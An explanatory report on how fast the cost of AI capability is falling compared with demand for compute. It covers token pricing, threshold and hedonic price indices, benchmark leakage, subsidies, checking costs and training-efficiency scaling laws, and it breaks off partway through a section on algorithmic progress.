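# Falling AI Costs and Rising Demand for Computing Power

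## Training, inference and the quantities being compared

The cost of running an artificial intelligence (AI) model of a given ability has fallen several-fold a year since the early 2020s. The computing power that companies buy for AI has grown several-fold a year over the same period. People often ask whether costs are falling faster than demand is rising. That question combines at least six quantities, some measured in dollars and others in arithmetic operations, and a few of them move in opposite directions.

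Most of the models in this report are large language models, programs that take in text and generate text. Each has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers by running enormous quantities of text through the model and correcting it as it goes. Inference is the running of the finished model each time someone uses it. Both work on tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 6,000-word contract is roughly 8,000 tokens. Sellers bill by the token, usually quoting a price per million, with one rate for the text a user supplies and a higher one for the text the model generates. "Reasoning" models generate long stretches of intermediate working before they answer, and the buyer pays for those tokens too.

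### What it takes to build a model and to run it

Engineers count computing power, or compute, in elementary arithmetic operations (FLOP). Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6. The extra 4 come from a backward pass through the model, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, according to the study notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* episode. These figures count only the parameters used in the calculation. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on token prices, cites a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, which reduces the compute needed 18-fold.

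Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Summarising the 6,000-word contract in 1,000 tokens means processing 9,000 tokens in all, at 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP each, or 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The developer would have to serve more than three billion such summaries before inference used as much compute as training.

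Inference for popular models can use as much compute as training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, an older analysis from a research group that tracks AI trends, cites a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. That is some 36 trillion a year, when developers were training models on around 10 trillion. Since training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, a year of inference used about as much compute as training a model. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that inference often uses far more compute than training over a model's whole life.

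Training is a one-off cost that comes to very little per user for a seller with a billion users, while inference adds a cost with every use. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, pays only for inference.

"A given ability" is usually measured with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 hard science questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from a firm that tests models, reports scores of 65% for experts with doctorates, 34% for skilled non-experts with web access, and 96.3% for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which they no longer separate the best models from the merely good ones. A long price series for a fixed score therefore mostly tracks the price of abilities that the leading models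 surpassed some time ago.

### One contract in 2023 and in 2026

A hypothetical law firm uses AI to summarise contracts. The figures below are invented, but their sizes are plausible. In 2023 only a leading model could produce a usable summary. By 2026 a small, cheap model does the job equally well, while the leading model does a better job by reasoning at length, checking each clause against the others and flagging the ones a court might not enforce.

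| | Leading model, 2023 | Cheap model, 2026 | Leading model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 200 billion | 5 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens per contract | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50,000 |
| Compute per contract (FLOP) | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10¹³ | 1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Price per million tokens | $30 | $0.10 | $10 |
| Cost per contract | $0.27 | $0.0009 | $0.50 |
| Contracts a year | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
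| Total compute (FLOP) | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Total spending | $270 | $18 | $500 |

The fixed-capability cost is the lowest cost of reaching a set standard at a given date. Here it fell 300-fold, from 27 cents to less than a tenth of a cent. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measure it by finding the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score at each date. As TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out, this measure does not track the average price of AI products, and a buyer who never switches models may see none of the fall.

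The frontier cost is the cost of using the most capable model available. In the example it nearly doubled, even though the leading model's price per token fell by two thirds, because the number of tokens per contract rose more than fivefold. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, give a more extreme example in which the price of inference falls 10-fold but a slightly better result takes 100 times as much inference, so the bill at the frontier rises 10-fold. They calculate the cost of running a benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the price of those tokens, which accounts for changes in token use that a seller's price list alone would not show.

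Total compute and total spending follow from two identities:

- compute used = number of tasks × compute per task
- spending = price × quantity

Both are true by definition, so neither can settle an argument about what will happen, but they force anyone making such an argument to say which factor they expect to change. Compute per task is itself the number of tokens per task multiplied by the FLOP per token. In 2026 the firm spends $518 in total, up from $270 in 2023, and uses about 3.3 times as much compute, even though a summary of the old quality now costs it almost nothing.

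Real figures behave the same way. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that between October and November 2026 paid token use rose 79%, the average price fell 39% and spending rose 8%. Multiplying 1.79 by 0.61 gives 1.09, which matches the reported rise in spending, allowing for rounding. The average is weighted by volume, so it drops when buyers move to cheaper models even if no seller changes a price, and the article mentions heavier use of two "Flash" models, from Tencent and DeepSeek. It does not identify whose transactions it covers, so the figures are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement of the market.

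A figure for "total spending on AI" means little unless it specifies whose spending it covers. The same article puts spending growth in October at 40%, while *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) puts it at 1.65%, using the payment records of American businesses that are customers of the finance company Ramp. The two figures cover different buyers and possibly different products.

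### Why a price fall is not a compute saving

In the example the price of an ordinary summary fell 300-fold but the compute it took fell only 40-fold. Something else has to account for the remaining factor of 7.5. Roughly:

price per token = FLOP per token × cost of each FLOP × markup

The cost of each FLOP depends on the cost of chips, electricity and engineers. Chips alone could explain a good part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, or about 3.3-fold over three years. That leaves a factor of about 2.3 for the markup and everything else. The markup can also fall below one, which means the seller subsidizes the buyer by losing money on each token.

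*Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, lists six causes for the fall in token prices between 2021 and 2024: better chips, coarser arithmetic (numbers stored in 4 bits instead of 16), software improvements, smaller models, better training techniques, and competition from open-source models, which squeezes margins. Only some of these would show up in a count of FLOP. Competition doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, better chips do the same arithmetic for less money, and coarser arithmetic makes each operation cheaper without reducing the number of operations.

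Gundlach and colleagues try to separate technical progress from the other causes of falling prices. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the hardware, and they use open-weight prices to remove most of the effect of profit margins. They then divide by the improvement in chips and treat what remains as technical progress in the models and the software. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year across all models, 4.6-fold among open-weight models, and 3.2-fold after the chip adjustment. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the corresponding figures were 11.7, 4.7 and 3.3. The overall price fell about twice as fast for mathematics as for science, yet the estimated technical gain is almost the same. The confidence intervals are wide (1.5 to 6.8 for the 3.2-fold figure on GPQA Diamond), and the method assumes that open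 and closed models improve technically at a similar pace. Even so, the mathematics result is a good reason not to treat price declines as a measure of efficiency gains.

Prices and costs can also diverge in the other direction. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reports that token prices fell during 2026 while rents rose for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Phillips concludes that the gap between what AI costs to provide and what companies can charge for it is widening. That may well be right, given a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, but token prices and GPU rents cannot establish it without data on how much compute each token uses. If buyers move to models that use a tenth of the compute per token, a seller can pay more for each chip, charge less for each token and keep the same margin.

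FLOP are an incomplete measure too, because serving text also depends on a chip's memory and on how quickly chips pass data to one another. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's computing capacity for AI grew 2.6-fold in a year when measured in arithmetic, and 4.6-fold when measured by how much work the chips could do in running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly.

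### The arithmetic of growth

Sources give rates as percentages, as "x-fold a year", as doubling or halving times and as orders of magnitude, and even careful people make mistakes converting between them. Percentage falls compound, so the annual fall is found by multiplying the fractions of the cost that remain after each period, not by adding the percentages. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a given score falls by 47% a quarter. After one quarter 0.53 of the cost remains, and after four quarters 0.53⁴, or about 0.08. One divided by 0.08 is roughly 13, so the cost falls about 13-fold a year, or by 92%.

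If a quantity grows or shrinks by a factor of g each year, it doubles or halves every log 2 ÷ log g years. The base-10 logarithm of g is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) it changes by each year. The growth figures in this table come from Epoch AI, and the price figure comes from Roodman and Bye.

| Quantity | Per year | Per quarter | Doubling or halving time | Orders of magnitude a year |
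|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a set benchmark score | ÷ 13 | −47% | 3.2 months | 1.1 |
| Compute used to train leading language models | × 5 | +50% | 5.2 months | 0.7 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | × 2.5 | +26% | 9 months | 0.4 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | × 1.49 | +10% | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

Logarithms turn the identities into sums, which makes them easy to check. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year while the compute rises 5-fold. Dividing 5 by 3.5 gives a 1.43-fold yearly gain in compute per dollar, close to the 1.49-fold gain it finds separately for chips.

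A 30% rise in performance per dollar and a 30% fall in cost are different rates of improvement. If performance per dollar rises by 30%, the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls to 1/1.3 of what it was, a drop of 23%. A 30% drop in cost is a 1.43-fold improvement. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.43 in their chip adjustment. They describe their source as finding that costs dropped 30% a year, but its title is *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*. Using 1.3 instead would change their GPQA Diamond estimate from 3.2 to 3.5. This possible slip makes little difference to that estimate, but over ten years the two readings would differ by a factor of about 2.6.

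Growth rates measured over short periods need even more caution. EconoTimes reported growth of 8% and 40% for consecutive months. Over a year, the first rate would compound to 2.5-fold and the second to 57-fold.

The 13 in the table and the 2.5 measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that costs are falling five times faster than demand is rising. The 13 is based on the cheapest supplier's price for an ageing standard of work, while the 2.5 is based on hardware sold for every purpose. Hardware sales also already reflect efficiency gains. If compute per task falls 3-fold in a year and total compute still grows 2.5-fold, people are running 7.5 times as many tasks of the old kind, or fewer than that if each task needs much more compute.

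The original question therefore has two parts. The first is whether total compute use rises or falls as each task takes less of it, which depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices and how much more demanding their tasks become. The second is who can afford a given capability, which depends on its cost relative to the buyer's budget and on whether the buyer has to train a model or only run one. The law firm's bill nearly doubled between 2023 and 2026, while the price of the summary it used to buy for 27 cents fell to a tenth of a cent.

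## The price of a fixed level of capability

The law firm's 300-fold saving is made up. Measuring a real saving requires old prices, old test scores and a rule for deciding when two models are equally good. Different rules give very different results, and published estimates of the yearly fall in price range from 7% to 900-fold. Much of that spread arises because researchers use the same name for different measurements.

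### The threshold method

Most studies follow the cheapest model that passes a fixed test. The researcher picks a benchmark and a score on it, such as 75% on GPQA Diamond, and works out what each model that reaches the score costs to run. For every date, the researcher then takes the lowest cost among the models on sale. Plotted over time, these lowest costs form a staircase, with a step down whenever a cheaper model passes the test or a seller cuts a price. The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the cost:

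log C(t) = a − bt

Here C is the lowest cost and t is time in years. With natural logarithms, the cost falls by a factor of eᵇ each year.

The choice of threshold score can greatly change the measured fall in price. Suppose that in January a model scores 76% at 20 cents a question. In April a second model scores 74% at 1 cent, in October a third scores 78% at 4 cents, and by the next January a fourth scores 90% at 2 cents. With a threshold of 75%, the cost falls from 20 cents to 4 and then to 2, a 10-fold fall in a year. With a threshold of 74%, the April model also qualifies, so the cost falls 20-fold, to 1 cent. Neither figure reflects how far the fourth model's score exceeds the threshold.

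The method doesn't require anyone to decide how much better a score of 90% is than a score of 75%. Its weakness is that at any date the whole series depends on one model, and on the test measuring that model fairly.

### Thirteenfold a year on average

Roodman and Bye apply the method to five benchmarks covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. Their 13-fold yearly fall is an average. Costs fell 39–43% a quarter (7- to 10-fold a year) for game puzzles and 50–52% a quarter (16- to 19-fold a year) for mathematics. According to TechSpot, the cost of a set score on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. When costs fall this unevenly, a yearly average does not reliably predict the next quarter's change.

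The rate of decline also depends on how recently models first reached the score. At first the cost falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the decline slows steadily over those two years, an ability that costs $1 a question when it first appears costs about a third of a cent by the end. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium before competition removes it. The pattern could also have a technical cause, since the first model to reach a score is often a large one that nobody has yet tried to shrink.

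Roodman and Bye also find that the price of AI has fallen four times faster than that of DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries. These multiples compare the logarithms of yearly improvements. TechSpot gives a 100-fold fall in battery prices between 1991 and 2024, which is a 1.15-fold improvement a year. AI's yearly improvement is 13-fold, and the logarithm of 13 is about 18 times the logarithm of 1.15. The comparison uses 33 years of battery prices but only a few years of prices from the very young AI market. The detailed AI data begin only in 2023, and Roodman and Bye rely on coarser evidence to extend the trend back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released its GPT-3 model.

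### The 725-fold example

The most widely repeated number from this work is a 725-fold fall in the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. Roodman and Bye estimate that OpenAI's o3, which they date to 31 January 2025, could reach that score for 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 0.04 cents a question.

Epoch AI's own table of releases dates o3 to 16 April 2025, not the end of January, as the summary has it. The January date fits o3-mini, a smaller model for which *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) first lists a price in February 2025. The mismatch probably originated in the full report behind the summary, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), because *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gave the same model and month five days before the summary came out. If the date is right and the model was o3-mini,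 the price fell about 80-fold a year. If the model was o3, the same fall took only about 15 months, and the yearly rate is between 160- and 210-fold.

The price at the other end of the comparison probably reflects a very recent cut. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Luna at launch, on 9 July 2026, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July. At the launch price, 0.04 cents buys at most 67 tokens of output, which is very little for working through a doctoral-level physics problem. After the cut it buys about 330, assuming that OpenAI reduced both rates equally. This single cut may therefore account for a factor of 5 out of the 725. OpenAI attributed it to more efficient ways of running the model, so that factor may still reflect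 a real saving.

Whichever model it was, the price in this example fell much faster than average. The example starts with an ability that was then close to the best available, and Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest for such abilities.

### Earlier and slower estimates

Zhu cites a 2024 estimate by Guido Appenzeller, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the cost of equivalent performance falls about tenfold a year. In March 2025, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI applied the threshold method to six benchmarks and found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, and the team was unsure whether they would continue. These figures are prices per token, so they don't include any rise in the number of tokens a model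 uses.

Gundlach and colleagues avoid that problem by pricing the whole test. They took scores and token counts from Epoch AI's records and recovered old prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' web pages. They used the cheapest provider of each model and dropped models listed as free, which they took to be promotions. For GPQA Diamond this gave them 138 prices for 93 models between April 2024 and November 2025. Instead of choosing one threshold, they fitted an equation to all the scores at once:

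log(cost of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

The logit of a score s, ln(s/(1 − s)), stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost for models with the same score. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer who cared only about these two things would ignore the rest.

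The yearly falls reported in the previous section, 5.3-fold for science and 11.7-fold for mathematics, are based on these models. Including every model lowers the rates to 3.8 and 7.0. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, Gundlach and colleagues found a 4.7-fold fall, but from only 13 prices and with a 90% interval from 0.7 to 32. A value below one means a rise, so fixing software could have become more expensive.

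The cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for models in the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond, but by a factor of only 1.7 for those in the lowest. This is consistent with the slowdown that Roodman and Bye observe, because models had first reached the low scores well before 2024.

Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight prices to estimate a technical gain of about 3-fold a year. This gain covers everything except chips, including better training data, distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one) and designs that use only part of a model for each token. In logarithms, it accounts for about 70% of the price fall for science but only 48% for mathematics. Another 37% of the fall for mathematics is the gap between open-weight models and the market as a whole, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to competition.

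The 3-fold figure is less certain than its agreement across two benchmarks suggests. It comes from the best-value open-weight models. Across all the open-weight models tested on GPQA Diamond, the cost at a given score fell 1.2-fold a year even before the adjustment for chips, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a separate measurement of energy efficiency, which showed a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware, or about 1.8-fold a year.

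### Matched-model and hedonic price indices

Statistical agencies face the same problem with computers and telephones, where a new product costs about as much as the old one but does more. They handle it in two standard ways, and Zhu applies both to AI.

A matched-model index tracks each product's price from month to month and averages the changes. A new product enters the average only in its second month, when it has an earlier price to compare with. A hedonic index estimates how price varies with quality across all the products on sale, and uses that estimate to measure how much the price of a given quality has changed.

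Suppose one model sells for $2 per million tokens and a better one for $4. Six months later, a new model as good as the better one launches at $2, while the two older models keep their prices. The matched-model index therefore stays the same, but a hedonic index falls because the typical price at the higher level of quality is now lower.

Zhu's data consist of 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, though the comparisons of capability cover about 500 models. To measure quality, Zhu combines 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model, θ. The method comes from educational testing. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, so two models can receive comparable numbers without having taken the same tests. The hedonic regression is then:

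log(price) = α + βθ + δₜ

The coefficient β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and δₜ is the effect of the month on price. The index follows δₜ. Zhu re-estimates the regression over successive 13-month windows because the premium for capability shrank during the period.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 7% a year. The hedonic index fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. An earlier quality-adjusted index from the OECD, which Zhu cites, fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or by a factor of 2.4 a year.

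The change in the hedonic index splits exactly into two parts:

change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

The first part was a rise of 0.07 a year, and the second was a fall of 0.58, so models did not get cheaper on average. The whole decline came from better models arriving at similar prices, and half of it came in two months, February and September 2025. The February arrivals included o3-mini and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the September ones included two small versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.

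From January to July 2026, the hedonic index rose by a total of 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. The first version of Zhu's paper included August 2026 and reported a faster decline, of 0.73 a year. August was the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones, and the switch brought in a largely different set of listings. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. Zhu's November 2026 version therefore ends in July.

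### How far the index depends on old benchmarks

The accuracy of a hedonic index depends on its measure of quality. Zhu's scale relies on ten older benchmarks, called anchors, to compare models from early 2024 with those from 2026. Developers themselves reported 40% of the scores on the anchors, compared with 19% of those on the other benchmarks.

Zhu looked for signs that test questions had leaked into training data. If they had, newer models should do better on a leaked benchmark than their general capability predicts. On six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test this way, the relationship between general capability and score differed for models from different years. That is consistent with leakage but doesn't prove it, because models from different years differ in other ways too. Comparing models released before and after a benchmark came out would be a more direct check, but this was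 impossible for seven of the ten anchors because nearly every model in the data is newer than those benchmarks.

Zhu then rebuilt the capability scale without the six suspect anchors. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings, but the price index changed much more. Zhu calculates the index in three ways, which differ in how they treat the uncertainty in each model's capability number.

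| Treatment of uncertainty in capability | Yearly log fall, all ten anchors | Yearly log fall, six anchors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the plausible range (chosen in advance) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Statistical correction for error | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Best estimate taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The reason is the distances between models. Removing the six anchors left the average gain in capability almost unchanged but roughly halved the estimated premium for capability in the second and third rows, so the same improvement counted for less in the index. Zhu does not know which treatment is correct. In the first row, which uses the method chosen in advance, the effect of removing the anchors is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

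Zhu also tried to build an index of the price per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it needs for a fixed set of tests. One version of the index rises 0.31 a year, another rises 0.79 and a third falls 0.48, and every interval includes zero. Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months. These data are too weak to show whether the quality-adjusted price of a task fell. They cover only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest in Epoch AI's data, so they can't refute the 13-fold estimate either.

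### Why 13-fold and 1.7-fold can both be right

The table puts the main estimates into the same units.

| Source | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a set score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test at a given score, best-value models | April 2024 – November 2025 | 5.3-fold (science), 11.7-fold (mathematics) |
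| Zhu, cheapest capable model | Lowest list price per token above a set capability | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.6- to 2.3-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | List price per token at constant capability, all models | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu, matched-model | Each model's own list price per token | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.07-fold |

Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model while Zhu averages over the market, but Zhu's third result suggests that this difference in method doesn't fully explain the gap between their estimates. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell only 1.6-fold a year, and among those above the 75th percentile it fell 2.3-fold.

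The age of the ability probably matters more. Fourteen models in Zhu's data were already above the first of those lines in January 2025, and seven were above the second. Several sellers therefore offered these abilities from the start. For such abilities, costs also fall more slowly in the threshold studies: 4.7-fold after two years in Epoch AI's data, and 1.7-fold in the lowest score band of Gundlach and colleagues. The 13-fold average also includes abilities in their first months, when the cost was falling 75-fold a year.

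The periods also differ. Zhu's period leaves out 2023 and 2024 and includes seven months of 2026 in which the price did not fall. Epoch AI's data include those two years and, for mathematics, the sharp price drop in mid-2026.

The cost of completing a task can fall even when the price per token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens, and eight months later took 5 million at roughly a third of the cost. The number of tokens fell almost 9-fold but the total cost fell only 3-fold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled, and an index of token prices would have shown an increase. Many models also have settings for how long they reason before answering, with the same list price per token at each setting. Roodman and Bye count it as a saving when a model reaches the required score on a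 shorter setting, but an index of list prices would miss this saving.

Zhu's results also depend heavily on which models go into the average, and the main index weights every listing equally, whether or not anyone buys it. For 56 models with usage records from one online marketplace in 2025, the hedonic index fell 7-fold. When models were weighted by the number of tokens they handled, it fell about 22-fold. The sample is small and covers one year, and the interval for the weighted figure runs from 5-fold to 58-fold. Still, the result suggests that quality-adjusted prices fell much faster for the models people were using than for the full catalogue.

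The right figure therefore depends on the user. A company that needs a fixed standard of work, tests new models regularly and switches when it can should expect price declines closer to the threshold estimates. A company that stays with one model should expect almost no decline, as the matched-model figure shows. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models, without hedonic adjustment, to price software in its consumer price index. If it priced AI services that way, it would miss most of the fall in the price of capability and so understate growth in the output of AI services.

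### Subsidies and leaked test questions

AI companies have raised huge sums from investors, and some sell at a loss. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked how much of the fall in prices is just a growing subsidy, and suggested that the curve would be much flatter if it included the losses.

A constant subsidy lowers the price but doesn't change how fast it falls, so the subsidy has to keep growing to produce a continuing fall. If a seller starts at break-even and cuts its price 13-fold a year while its costs stay the same, it recovers 8 cents of every dollar it spends after one year and less than one cent after two. Subsidies can't plausibly explain three years of such falls, though either subsidies or shrinking profit margins could explain a factor of two or three.

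Open-weight models offer a rough test of how much subsidies and margins affect the fall in prices, because a host has little to gain by losing money on a model that its customers can get elsewhere. On GPQA Diamond, prices for open-weight models fell almost as fast as those for all models, which leaves a factor of only about 1.15 a year to be explained by subsidies and margins together. For mathematics, the corresponding factor is 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues also find that models scoring between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond dropped suddenly in price, while open-weight models did not, and they read this as a sign of competition. The test is limited because hosting companies also have investors who could fund losses.

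Leaked test questions are harder to dismiss. A cheap new model that has memorised some of the answers can pass a threshold without having the ability it is supposed to represent, which makes the measured cost fall faster than the real cost. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a model that memorises the answers to ten it would otherwise have got wrong gains about five points. As the invented example showed, a single point can double the measured fall.

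The threshold method also tends to select models that do unusually well on the test being used, whether through leakage, deliberate tuning or luck. The cheapest model to pass is more likely to be one of these when there are more models to choose from, and the number in Zhu's data above the median capability of January 2025 rose from 14 to 268 in a year and a half. Gundlach and colleagues make a related point about their own best-value models, which they describe as optimised for cost on a particular set of benchmarks, while most developers have other aims as well.

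Nobody has measured how much of the 13-fold figure comes from this. Zhu's audit shows that the share could be substantial, since removing the suspect benchmarks cut the estimated decline by a third to more than half. The remaining decline was still about five times the matched-model rate, but only one of the three intervals excluded zero. These reductions can't be applied directly to the threshold method, which relies on scores on one test and doesn't use the distances between models.

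### Work that someone has to check

Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that a benchmark score leaves out most of what it costs to get real work done. Someone has to notice when the model has failed, run it again and approve the result.

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen even when failed attempts are counted. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success to get the expected cost of a correct answer. Gundlach and colleagues report that this expected cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

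Checking makes a much bigger difference. If each attempt costs c, checking it costs k and a proportion p of attempts pass, the expected cost of an accepted result is:

(c + k) ÷ p

This assumes that the checker catches every mistake and that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. The second assumption is optimistic, because a model that misreads a clause once may well misread it again.

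Suppose the law firm pays a lawyer $10 to check each summary, and 75% of the summaries are acceptable. In 2023, when using the model cost 27 cents per summary, each acceptable summary cost the firm $13.69. By 2026, using the model costs less than a tenth of a cent per summary, and each acceptable summary costs $13.33. A 300-fold fall in the price of the AI reduced the cost of the work by 3%. If the price had stayed at its 2023 level but 95% of the summaries had been acceptable, the cost would have fallen to $10.81.

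The threshold method holds the score fixed, so it leaves out gains in reliability, which in this example are worth about eight times as much as the price fall. How far cheaper tokens reduce the cost of real work depends on k. When a computer can check the result, as with a mathematical proof in a formal language or a program that has to pass automated tests, k is close to zero and the total cost can fall almost as fast as the price of the model, but wages make up most of the total when a person has to read every result.

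## How much less compute it takes to train a model of given ability

Prices show what it costs to run a model. To measure what it takes to train one, researchers usually count arithmetic operations instead of dollars, so that chip prices and profit margins don't affect the result. They estimate how much compute a developer needs today to match a model from an earlier year. For language models, the most commonly quoted estimate is that the compute needed halves every eight months. That rate comes from a careful study, but it probably doesn't apply to small models, and it doesn't account for the kind of training behind much of the recent progress.

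### The scaling law behind the estimates

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and its loss measures how bad those predictions are. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token, and the loss is the average penalty. A loss of zero would require predicting every token with certainty, which no model can do because people don't write that predictably.

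Loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters and data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues described the relationship with a formula of the kind known as a scaling law:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third from having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. The first section's hypothetical developer, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, would therefore reach a loss of 1.69 + 0.074 + 0.094, or about 1.86.

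The formula describes one set of training methods. To allow for better methods, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

N_eff = N × exp(g_N × t) and D_eff = D × exp(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. A model trained with the same N and D reaches a lower loss each year, as if it had more parameters and more data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

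Suppose new methods make each parameter and each training token twice as effective. The developer can then train a model with 50 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens and still reach a loss of 1.86, using 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 6 × 10²⁴. The compute-equivalent gain is the compute the old method needs for a given result divided by the compute the new method needs, which here is 4.

### Halving every eight months

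Ho and colleagues gathered published results for more than 400 language models on two collections of text, WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and the older Penn Treebank. For 231 of the models, they had the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data that the formula requires. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and the largest used more than 100 million times as much compute as the smallest. The main analysis includes at most three models from any one paper, because near-copies would make the result look more certain than it is.

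The team then tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose among them by how well each predicted the results of models it had not been fitted to. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 14 months, or from a 5.3-fold to a 1.8-fold fall each year.

Ho and colleagues also found that extra compute contributed more to progress than better methods did. Over the period, better methods multiplied effective compute by roughly 22,000, while actual compute grew about 10-million-fold.

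A study like this relies on what developers chose to do, and the developers with the best methods also tend to have the most compute. A 2025 note by Whitfill argues that correcting for this could shrink the estimated progress by an order of magnitude. The equation also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every model size. Ho and colleagues tested three versions that allowed other patterns, including exponents that change over time, and these fitted almost as well. Their data therefore can't show whether progress helped small and large models equally.

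### Two changes account for most of the gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to try to work out which inventions were responsible for the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach also led the study of benchmark prices in the previous section.

The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers replace one component of a modern model with an older one, retrain the model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. They used a tiny transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, which determines how strongly each unit responds, saved 17% of the compute. A better way of encoding each token's position in the text saved 44%, and changes to the schedule for adjusting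 the learning rate saved less than 5%. The largest efficiency gains were a little under twofold.

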